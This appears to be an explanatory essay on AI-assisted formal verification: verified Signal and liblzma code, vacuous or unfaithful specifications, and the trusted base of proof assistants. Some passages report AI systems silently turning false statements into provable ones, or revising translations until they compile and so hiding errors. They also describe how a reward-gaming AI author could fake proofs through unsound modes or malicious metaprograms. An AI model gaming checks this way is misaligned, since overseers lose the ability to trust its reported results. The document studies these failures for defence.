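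For some software, a proof that it never crashes is close to worthless, since a messaging app that sends everything unencrypted might never crash. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to try to prove something more relevant. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the system had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions.

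EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the theorems, which cover the handshake that starts a conversation (PQXDH) and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the encryption keys during it. Outsiders must not be able to read messages (confidentiality) or forge them (authenticity). A thief who steals the current keys must not be able to read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and must lose access to later ones once the keys have changed (post-compromise security).

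The team proved these properties against attackers with ordinary computers in the computational model, where the attacker can be any efficient algorithm. The theorem limits the attacker's chance of success, provided that the underlying ciphers are hard to break. For an attacker with a future quantum computer, the team proved only that the handshake stays secret, and it used the simpler symbolic model. That model treats encryption as a box that nobody can open without the key, so the proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the mathematics of the cipher.

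The Lean proof is over three million lines long according to DeepMind's announcement, and about 6.5 million according to EconoTimes, which cites the research paper. People have to trust another 26,000 lines, which state the security properties and describe AArch64, the ARM instruction set that most phones use. These lines are less than 1% of the text, but reading them at 50 lines an hour would take one person 13 weeks of full-time work, though the description of AArch64 can be reused for other programs.

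The work took four weeks. As in the Anthropic trial, the binary was a harness. This one was a small command-line program that uses Signal's official library, libsignal, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The theorems don't cover the rest of the library or the app. They also don't cover key generation, so a phone that produced predictable keys could expose every message even if all the theorems held. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely.

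The team tested whether the theorems were strong enough to rule out real mistakes by putting two old bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases it obtained a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is a better test than most specifications get, but results from two known bugs are little evidence that the theorems rule out kinds of mistake nobody has thought of. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work had increased his confidence in the privacy the code provides.

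### Smaller projects with closer human control

Other projects give people more say over what the agents prove. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) concerns liblzma, a compression library. Each function has a contract, which states what the function may assume and must guarantee. Agents write and repair the proofs and can propose changes to a contract, but a person has to approve each change before the agents use it in other proofs. The project proved 22 function bodies correct.

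It also found places where the code, when given no input, adds zero to a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) or subtracts one null pointer from another. Compilers usually handle this harmlessly, but the C standard doesn't define what should happen. liblzma became famous when an attacker hid a back door in its release and build files, which a proof about the library's source code would not have prevented.

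*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. Proof is the strongest of four checks. The software must also reproduce published test results exactly and communicate correctly with independent programs such as OpenSSH. The last check measures whether the software's running time depends on secret data, since an attacker might work out a key from small differences in timing. An ordinary specification of a function's output doesn't cover running time, so proving that the code meets it could not reveal this dependence.

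### Proving code or patching it

The main alternative to proof is to have AI systems find and fix as many bugs as possible. Anthropic does this on a larger scale than it proves theorems. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software within six months. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

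Patching has big practical advantages. It works on code of any size in any language, and nobody has to write a specification or model a processor. It can also find bugs that a no-crash theorem doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) studies logic bugs, which break unwritten rules about how software should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer use the same voucher twice without anything crashing. Testing tools need a bug oracle, an automatic sign that a run has gone wrong, and logic bugs rarely give one. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

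Like fuzzing, a proof based on a fuzz harness can miss logic bugs, because both detect only crashes. The theorem can be true of a program that contains a logic bug unless the harness checks the rule that the bug breaks. For these bugs, an AI system that reads the code is currently more useful than the proofs in the October trial.

Nobody can tell when patching has removed every vulnerability. Suppose a program has 20 vulnerabilities and a search has an 85% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, and an attacker may need only one. The risk is lower if attackers use the same models as defenders, because a model will probably miss the same bugs for both. A defender who searches first would then remove most of what an attacker could find, but would have to search again when a better model appears. A theorem about all inputs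 holds however capable the attacker's model is, as long as the theorem's assumptions are true of the real system.

Patching also depends on people's time. Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates. At the same rate, the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, while the models keep finding new ones. Projects can get reports faster through Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which sends them without human review. It is meant for projects that already keep up with reports of serious vulnerabilities, but Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

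Maintainers' attention remains a bottleneck as long as proof keeps uncovering bugs, as with the hundreds of patches from the October trial. Once a library is proved not to crash, though, crashes within the theorem's scope can't turn up later, so reports of them should stop.

The two strategies also overlap, because trying to prove something about a program is a good way to find bugs in it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize part of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions (faults that depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks run). Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider the bugs real but point out that such an exercise doesn't show whether the code is correct.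 They add that a formal model can be useful even without a finished proof, for example as a reference for fuzzers to check the program against.

Proof makes the most sense for a small library that handles untrusted data and is used in thousands of other programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* roughly agrees. It considers widely used code under 200,000 lines the lower-risk investment, if there are concrete plans to get people to use the verified version. For larger codebases and shorter deadlines, it recommends looking at other defences as well.

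### Obstacles to ordinary use

Most software is harder to prove correct than a compression library. A typical business application uses a database, a payment company and several other services, and handles many users at once. The models in the October trial and in Zellic's project cover programs that do one thing at a time. To prove that a customer never pays twice, someone would also have to specify what the payment company's system does when a connection fails during a payment, and that system may change without notice.

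The desired property can also be hard to state. For compression, it can be stated exactly, since decompressing must return the original data. For protocols like Signal's, cryptographers have refined definitions of security for decades. No such definition exists for a good search result or a clear page layout. In a messaging app, proof may therefore suit the encryption but not most of what users see.

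Having to redo proofs after each change made them too much work for most code that changes daily, according to *formal verification goes mainstream 2026*, a set of notes on the field. In the October trial, a machine generates the statements and writes the proofs, so nobody has to repair a proof by hand. But a theorem about a binary applies only to that exact file. A new compiler version can change the file even if the library's code stays the same, so the old theorem no longer covers what people run. Lim and colleagues suggest reusing proofs for components that several libraries share, which would also help with maintenance.

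Lim and colleagues also list the token cost of writing proofs among the main things to reduce. Line count is a poor guide to that cost. Fang and Xiong's agents used about 11,000 tokens per line of Rocq in their RISC-V interpreter, and at that rate 180 million lines would take about two trillion tokens. The real number is probably much lower, because proofs about machine code repeat the same kinds of step thousands of times.

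Kleppmann explains why even a moderate price can put companies off. For most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the damage. Cheaper proofs don't change who bears that damage. A company that doesn't pay for its bugs has little reason to pay even a small amount to prevent them, unless customers, insurers or the law demand it.

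Developers' habits are also slow to change. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) observes that annotations such as loop invariants require knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed, and proposes a tool that uses a language model to add them. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that culture would soon limit the adoption of formal verification more than technology would. Eleven months later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers formal verification mainstream, citing new companies and the interest of developers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. He still doesn't feel confident when he hears that a system is formally verified, because people mean very different things by the phrase.

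Proof is also hard to fit into the casual way many people now use coding agents. They describe a program in a sentence or two, try the result and ask for changes until it looks right. They often discover what they want only by using the program, so there is no settled specification to prove the program against, and each change of mind can make both the specification and the proof obsolete. This is a good reason not to write proofs for a prototype that someone will throw away next week.

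For code that lasts, a specification can make an agent's work easier. *The Prover Is the Judge* notes that a failed proof shows the agent what to fix. A vague request gives it nothing to check its work against. Ma and colleagues' results on ordinary bug fixing also suggest a benefit from specifications, but only for a model that had help with its proofs. Kleppmann imagines combining specification with casual coding, so that people state the properties they care about and an agent improvises the code and its proof. People would still have to decide on those properties, which casual coding lets them postpone.

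## Who writes the specification, and how can anyone tell it is right?

Once people have decided what a program should do, someone has to write it down in a formal language. Experts spent years doing this for seL4. In the October trial the specifications came from existing tests, and in secure program synthesis an AI system writes them. Whoever writes the specification, it may not describe what people want, or the formal model may not match the code they run, and a proof checker detects neither fault.

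Tolmach and Klaus use a concurrent queue, a waiting list that several processes can change at once, to show how much must be decided before a proof begins. Someone could prove that the queue never accesses the wrong memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled process can't hold up all the others. They must also decide whether to account for the computer running out of memory, and which operations to treat as a single step. Each choice leads to a different theorem, and the same queue may satisfy one but violate another.

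### Specifications that say too little

The specification of the list-maximum function had two conditions. Removing or replacing them lets in more and more wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7:

| Postcondition | Results it allows |
|---|---|
| In the list, and at least as large as every element | 7 |
| At least as large as every element | 7, 8, a million |
| In the list | 5, 3 or 7 |
| Not negative | 0, or any other non-negative number |

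With the last of these, a program that does no work at all passes. This Dafny version follows an example by Vempaty and colleagues:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The proof is valid, but Dafny only checks that 0 is at least 0. The name `MaxCorrect` doesn't affect the check, though a hurried reader who sees it in the `ensures` clause may well assume that the method returns the maximum.

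A precondition can also make a proof vacuous. If it requires something impossible, such as a list that is both empty and non-empty, every program meets the specification because no input satisfies the precondition.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four kinds of fault with one task. The program receives a sorted array and a number, and must return the number's first position, or −1 if it is absent.

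| Fault | Example | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | No number may occur twice | The proof says nothing about arrays with duplicates |
| Precondition too loose | The array need not be in order | A correct binary search fails, because it relies on the order |
| Postcondition too strict | −1 is not allowed | No program passes, because an absent number has no valid answer |
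| Postcondition too loose | Any position of the number will do | A program that returns the wrong position passes |

Preconditions that are too strict and postconditions that are too loose are the dangerous faults for a supervisor, because the proof succeeds but covers less than it seems to. The other faults block correct programs, which wastes work but attracts attention.

### Models that describe a different system

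Verus and Dafny check the code itself. For large distributed systems, engineers often instead prove properties of a formal model, which is a simplified description of how the system moves between states. TLA+ is a popular language for such models.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, by the team behind the modelling agent Specula, describes asking Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Etcd uses Raft, a published method for getting servers to agree. Claude's model compiled and ran without errors, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

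SysMoBench measures how well language models write TLA+ specifications of real systems. It gives a model the source code of eleven systems and tests whether the resulting TLA+ compiles, runs, conforms to recorded behaviour of the real system, and satisfies key safety and progress properties. Leading models scored near 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the properties.

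Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had two kinds of error. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, and when a server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. The model kept both votes, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. It also rejected any message from a later election round than the server's own. In every election, the real code updates the server's round number and then handles such messages, so the model left out states that the real system reaches. The extra states might cause false alarms, but the missing ones are worse, because a proof about the model would not rule out a bug that occurs only in those states.

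These averages are for language models on their own. The SIGOPS article says that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore a repository and revise their work, are already good at this kind of modelling. Specula gets full marks for conformance and properties on the current tasks. So an AI system can write models that match recorded behaviour, but the fact that a model compiles is poor evidence that it matches.

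### What "verified" meant in two pipelines

The zero-returning program above passes two of the three checks that Vempaty and colleagues distinguish:

1. **Acceptance.** Does the verifier accept the program?
2. **Binding.** Does at least one postcondition refer to something in a separate specification file?
3. **Fidelity.** Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

The binding check is mechanical and requires at least one of a method's postconditions to mention a predicate or function defined in the specification file. It takes under ten milliseconds per component because it only inspects the names in the program.

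Vempaty and colleagues applied it to a reproduction of Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula's system, which uses Dafny as an intermediate language. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three sets of Python exercises. The last two columns of the table give shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

| Exercises | Dafny accepts | Any postcondition | Postcondition tied to the specification file |
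|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The example in the prompt probably explains much of this. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the accepted proofs therefore show only that the program is well formed and terminates, and do not establish any general property of its answer.

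Vempaty and colleagues don't regard this as a defect of the original system, which was designed to work this way. They also warn against reading the gap between 99.1% and 1.9% as a measure of vacuous proofs. The binding check rejects a method with the useful postcondition "the result equals 2x" but accepts a named predicate that is always true. The finding that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition is stronger evidence, since their proofs can't guarantee a correct answer. All the results come from one model, and the study doesn't separate the model's habits from the effect of the prompt.

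The researchers' own system, VCG, also used to produce proofs that failed the binding check. An internal audit found such proofs in about 27% of verified components, so the researchers made the check compulsory. They then ran hidden tests on Rust programs in which every component had passed. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

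A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, test software that ran the program incorrectly, or a wrong expected answer in the benchmark. The study doesn't report which cause was most common.

VeriContest also tests the specification directly. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed the full set of checks, which includes the specification test. The other 781 gave the right answers, but their specifications were not good enough to guarantee this, a problem that running the programs would never have revealed.

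### Translations that change the meaning

Most requirements start out in ordinary language, and translating them into a formal specification can introduce errors that are hard to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches its maximum. A faithful translation says that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Swapping the two phrases gives the statement that for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and both have proofs.

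Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested in *FaithformBench* how translators handle mistakes in the original text. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions and had a language model make each one false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove or refute every translation. If a false step becomes a provable theorem, the translator must have changed its meaning, a change they call "silent correction".

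One correct step said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, since 3² × 5 = 45. The altered version said 51. A specialised translator called Kimina produced this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim is now provable. In the version with 45, Kimina had correctly made x a real number.

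All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, made the most silent corrections on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training these systems to produce correct Lean proofs. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, which have no such training, made far fewer.

The method finds only errors that change whether a step is true or false. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while losing everything else about the steps.

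Compiler feedback can cause silent corrections too. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs students write in ordinary language. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, so that the matrices no longer had compatible sizes. The literal translation did not compile, so the system revised the translation until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake despite instructions to keep it.

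*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this feedback on translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges from different companies each gave it at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were faithful. With feedback from Lean, 203 compiled and 127 were faithful. Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but the number that compiled and failed the judges also rose, from 9 to 76.

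An agent with all the tools in the study produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, and 57.7% passed as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus cite slightly higher figures, 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of its 67 rejected translations were wrong. One of these said that a set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions and the theorem is false. One reviewer gave this translation 10 out of 10 and another gave it 2. Reviewers can miss such errors if they don't know the definitions behind a statement.

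Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, passed 83.3% for each. Two other AI systems, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the 54 rejections and classified just 4 as translation errors. The models may have seen these textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that passed. Textbook theorems are also easier to translate than most software requirements, because their authors have already tried to state them exactly.

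### Asking another model to read the specification

An AI judge is the easiest remedy to set up. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications of programming problems, and it approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test. Judges from two companies seem to do better. Zhang and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 approvals in a random sample of translations by the prover Aristotle. But agreement was high partly because most of the translations were faithful. Only six of those that compiled were unfaithful, and the judges missed two of the six.

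An improving author also makes a judge's complaints less useful. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, f the share of good ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of bad ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that point to a real error is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

With f and m both at 10%, 79% of rejections are justified when 30% of the specifications are wrong, but only 8% are justified when 1% of the specifications are wrong. In the second case, a person who looks into each rejection would spend most of their time on good specifications, and the judge would still miss one in ten bad ones.

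### Running the specification on good and bad examples

A specification can have its own tests. The tester supplies correct results that the postcondition should accept and wrong ones that it should reject, and does the same for the precondition with valid and invalid inputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition "not negative" accepts the correct result, 7, but also accepts 0, so a test that supplies 0 as a wrong result exposes the fault.

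Verus specifications are logical formulas and normally can't run on concrete data, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature that turns them into Rust functions. Their examples come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input designed to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test case that the precondition should reject. If the input is valid and the rival's program gives a wrong answer, the input and wrong answer together become a test case that the postcondition should reject.

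Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the 581 problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%. It would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only valid inputs and correct outputs, so about a quarter of the specifications that passed those tests accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The models saw only three sample tests, all of acceptable behaviour. Hiding the rest matters if whoever writes the specification is untrusted, because a model that knew all the tests could write a specification to fit them.

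A model that can solve a problem may still specify it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single correct answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python. GPT-5.3 Codex is now several generations old, so newer models may write better specifications.

The tests themselves have gaps. To measure them, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, took good specifications, made 943 deliberate changes and counted how many their tests caught:

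| Change | Caught |
|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 391 of 394 |
| Looser precondition | 46 of 62 |
| Looser postcondition | 334 of 415 |
| Stricter postcondition | 0 of 72 |

The zero is less alarming than it looks, because Verus had confirmed that each program still met its stricter postcondition, so a correct result from that program could hardly violate it. The 81 looser postconditions that the tests did not clearly catch are a bigger concern, because each could let a faulty program through. The tests usually missed a change because they lacked the right example. In one task, deleting the condition N > 0 made N = 0 a permitted input, but every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule, so the specification still rejected them all.

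### Comparing one specification with another

A logical comparison covers every case, if a trusted reference exists. Write P and Q for the new precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ for those of the reference. Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four statements:

- P₀ ⇒ P: the new specification covers every input that the reference covers.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: the reference accepts every output that the new one accepts.
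- P ⇒ P₀: the new specification covers no extra inputs.
- Q₀ ⇒ Q: the new specification accepts every output that the reference accepts.

If all four hold, the specifications are equivalent. The postcondition "not negative" fails the second because it is too loose: it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. It also fails the fourth because it is too strict: it rejects −2, the right answer for the list −5, −2.

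Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, with specifications written mostly by models from 2024 and 2025. They looked for empty conditions, ran examples and compared each specification with a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The rest weren't all wrong, because Verus may fail to prove two specifications equivalent even when they are. About 24% had stronger evidence against them, either a failed example or a condition that Verus proved empty. Of the specifications that passed the examples, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to the reference, so examples alone were a weak guarantee of equivalence.

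The reference specification can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of 762 references as suspicious and found probable defects in 36 of them. One was for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, and it didn't require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from a translation from Dafny. All eleven accepted specifications that models had written for this task included the missing condition, and ten of them were equivalent to the reference once the researchers added it. When several models include a guarantee that the reference lacks, it can therefore be worth rechecking the reference, although models that share training data may also share a misunderstanding.

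### Comparing the model with the code

The simplest test for the second kind of failure is to run the model and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend doing this with automatically generated inputs, which they call differential fuzzing. It doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, but if a mechanical translator produced the model, each mismatch can be traced to a faulty translation rule, and correcting that rule fixes the translation of every program that uses it. If a language model did the translation, someone can correct only that one translation.

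Distributed systems are harder to compare, because the result depends on timing as well as input. SysMoBench records runs of the real system and splits them into steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A tool then checks whether the TLA+ model allows each step. Every action gets a separate score, so an engineer can see, for example, that the model handles votes incorrectly but matches the system on everything else.

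The recordings have to include the relevant behaviour. In one run on an operating system's lock, SysMoBench couldn't check one of the lock's operations because the recorded program had never used it. The recordings also show only what the system did, so they can't reveal that a model allows steps the system could never take, unless something else excludes those steps. Specula's full marks don't rule out either problem.

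A proved translator gives a stronger guarantee. Tolmach and Klaus explain that its developers show that it handles each construct of the language correctly, then extend the result to whole programs by induction on program structure. CompCert's proof works this way. A deliberately simplified model of a protocol needs a different kind of proof, one showing that every relevant behaviour of the code has a counterpart in the model. Tolmach and Klaus note that automatic formalization tends to skip this step.

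### Inferring properties from code

When nobody has written a specification, a tool can try to infer one from the program, but the result may include the program's mistakes. For example, a tool could correctly infer that the faulty list function that starts with `best = 0` returns the largest element or 0, whichever is greater. The program would satisfy this specification because the specification includes the bug.

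Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models make this mistake even when they have the requirement in English. They gave three models 903 faulty C programs with the original problem descriptions, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. The programs should fail verification against a faithful specification, but only about a quarter of the 2,709 attempts produced one, according to an automatic classification that agreed moderately well with human reviewers.

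In 185 attempts, the verifier accepted a faulty program. The specification was too weak in 74 of these and followed the code's wrong behaviour in the other 111. GPT-5.5 made fewer such errors than the other models, but in 27 of its 33 the specification followed the wrong behaviour. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify, so current systems may well do better.

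A correct program can also lead to an uninformative proof. One problem in the study defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks for the number of cells at stage n. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof was immediate. Given the problem description as well, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which is closer to what the user asked for, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program matches that definition. A benchmark that counted only successful proofs would score the first postcondition higher, even though it just repeats the code.

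The share of faithful specifications rose from 25.0% to 29.5% when the models were asked to study the requirement first and then revise the specification using the verifier's feedback. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse, apparently because it kept changing specifications that were already right. Inferred properties are still useful as a draft for someone to correct, or as a record of current behaviour that a later rewrite must preserve.

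### Asking people about behaviour

Many people can judge an example more easily than a formula. One proposal is to have a fuzzer collect varied behaviours of a program and ask the user which look right and why. A tool would then infer properties from the answers. For the faulty list function, the question might be whether the largest of −5 and −2 should be 0, which a user can answer without knowing logic.

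Such a question could expose some of the faults that benchmarks have caught. In *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote a postcondition for a task in which a list of digits represents a number in reverse. The postcondition accepted 2, 1, 0, which stands for 012, when the answer should have been 2, 1. A user who saw the two results side by side would probably notice the extra zero.

The method would depend on the choice of examples. A thousand lists of positive numbers would not reveal the problem with negative ones. A tool could look for inputs on which two plausible specifications disagree and have the user judge only those. The Codeforces hacks offer some indirect support, since carefully chosen examples exposed many faults, but experienced programmers were looking for those faults. The proposal still needs trials with ordinary users.

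*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues that most of the other research depends on specification tools, which are still missing. It also argues that specifications have to change during a project, because agents often discover that the original plan was wrong. Mike Dodds, who helped coin the term SFO, has been setting up an organisation to work on such tools. It would be a focused research organisation, which is a non-profit built around a single technical problem. Its host would be Convergent Research, which also hosts the group that develops Lean. In spring 2026 the organisation was doing initial work and raising money, so it had no tools whose success anyone could measure.

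### How much should a specification settle?

If people strongly distrust the AI system writing a program, they could specify the program so completely that only one solution is possible. The computer scientist John Regehr calls this "zero-degree of freedom". The AI system would then only search for that solution and could not add anything of its own.

For a function's results, a machine can check whether any freedom remains. If φ(L, m) says that m is an acceptable result for the list L, the test is to prove that

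φ(L, m) and φ(L, n) together imply m = n, for all L, m and n.

The correct list-maximum specification passes, and "not negative" fails because it accepts both 0 and 1. This test needs no reference or examples, but it only finds specifications that are too loose. A specification of the smallest element would also pass, although the user asked for the largest. The test also checks only the result, so a program could still be very slow or leak a secret through its running time.

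Specifications for many tasks should leave some choices open. A route planner may find two equally short routes, and requiring a particular one would add a rule that nobody wants. A specification with no ambiguity can also be nearly as long as the program, so reading it would save people much less time than intended. A partial specification, such as one that only rules out crashes, is short enough to read but leaves the rest of the program's behaviour to whoever writes the program.

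A mixed approach would fully specify critical code, such as the code that handles card payments, and leave parts like the page layout to the model. It is hard to decide which parts are safe to leave unspecified, because a payment page that shows the wrong recipient can cost a user as much money as a fault in the payment code.

### Do better tools only move the question?

The reader who commented that formalization splits one question in two also argued, more pessimistically, that better tools move the question of what people want somewhere else rather than remove it.

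The remedies above support this. Tests depend on someone knowing which answers are right, and a comparison depends on a reference that may be wrong. When a tool infers properties from code, someone still has to judge whether the code does what it should. Even the uniqueness test can't show whether a specification should require the largest element or the smallest. If each check needed another formal check to justify it, the process would never end.

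But moving a question can make it much easier to answer. A person can answer "Is 0 the largest of −5 and −2?" in a second, while an expert may need an hour to spot the same fault in a long formula. The commenter also proposed more research on validation, including how to tell when a check passes for the wrong reason, rather than giving up on tools. The objection is strongest where people haven't yet decided what they want, or where nobody thinks to ask about the important case. A tool can suggest more cases, but a person still has to recognise the bad ones.

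## What can still go wrong when the proof checks?

A program may still fail even if its specification is exactly right and a proof assistant has accepted the proof, because the proof relies on a trusted base. For the list-maximum function, this base includes the logic behind the proof, any added axioms, the kernel and the software around it, the compiler, the processor, and the runtime, which is the supporting code that every compiled program uses for jobs such as obtaining memory.

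Faults in the axioms or the kernel can make a false theorem look proved. Faults in the compiler, runtime or processor leave the theorem true, but the running program behaves differently from the one in the theorem. Most verified code also runs alongside unverified code, which no theorem covers.

### The logic and the axioms

Lean's logic is probably the safest layer. Werner and Carneiro showed that it is free of contradictions exactly when an extended version of ZFC, the standard set theory, is too. The extension assumes infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further and show that Lean and the extended set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. These include statements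 about what a program computes, so Lean's logic can't prove any such statement that the set theory couldn't.

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof, and users can add their own. One false axiom can make every theorem worthless. Suppose someone adds 0 = 1. For any numbers a and b, multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so a = b. One can then prove that a function that always returns 0 returns the largest number in any list. For the same reason, a kernel bug that lets through a proof of one contradiction makes every statement provable.

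The defence is to run a single Lean command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The Lean Language Reference names three standard axioms as harmless. Any unfinished proof that the theorem relies on shows up as an extra axiom, and so does any result that Lean obtained by running compiled code instead of using the kernel. The check mark beside a theorem in Lean's editor is weaker evidence, because it appears even if the theorem uses an earlier one whose proof is unfinished.

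Even a harmless axiom can make a proof unsuitable for a particular purpose. Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel give the example of the axiom of choice, one of the standard three, which lets a proof establish that something exists without giving a way to compute it. An AI system might use it to make a proof easier, leaving the user with a valid theorem but not the working algorithm they wanted.

The printed list of axioms can also change when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an account by AI models of checking the 26 Lean files behind their website, describes a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35 listed two axioms for it and Lean 4.36 listed three, because the newer release proved the same elementary fact in a different way. An automatic check should therefore compare the list with a set of permitted axioms rather than with an earlier list.

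### Software around the kernel

Hardly anyone writes proofs in the raw form that the kernel checks. Lean users define their own notation and use metaprograms, which are programs that build statements and proofs. The kernel checks the result, so an honest mistake in a metaprogram does little harm. But metaprograms run when someone builds the project, and the Lean manual warns that they can do anything on that computer. A malicious one could record a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel, or change the meaning of a symbol so that a theorem looks right but means something else.

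Dougherty and von Hippel argue that proof assistants are not robust against adversarial authors because they rely on the good faith of whoever writes the proof. Their example is ACL2, an older prover with a mode in which users take responsibility for soundness. The mode is useful for connecting proofs to real programs, but it also permits a "proof" that 1 + 1 = 3. Someone who received such a file from a colleague would read the part that uses this mode very carefully, but Dougherty and von Hippel assume that the author is an AI system that tends to game its reward. In the issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, they also counted 83 reports of proofs of false statements, nine of them still open.

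One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses reflected its developers' priorities rather than a fundamental difficulty. The reader also thought proof assistants were much closer to withstanding an adversary than other systems used in AI training, so fixing them was a promising project. Dougherty and von Hippel's view is similar, since they count hardened proof cores among the things that would make secure program synthesis work.

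Lean's developers have since done much of this engineering. The manual describes four levels of checking, each of which adds to the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Every imported file and axiom |
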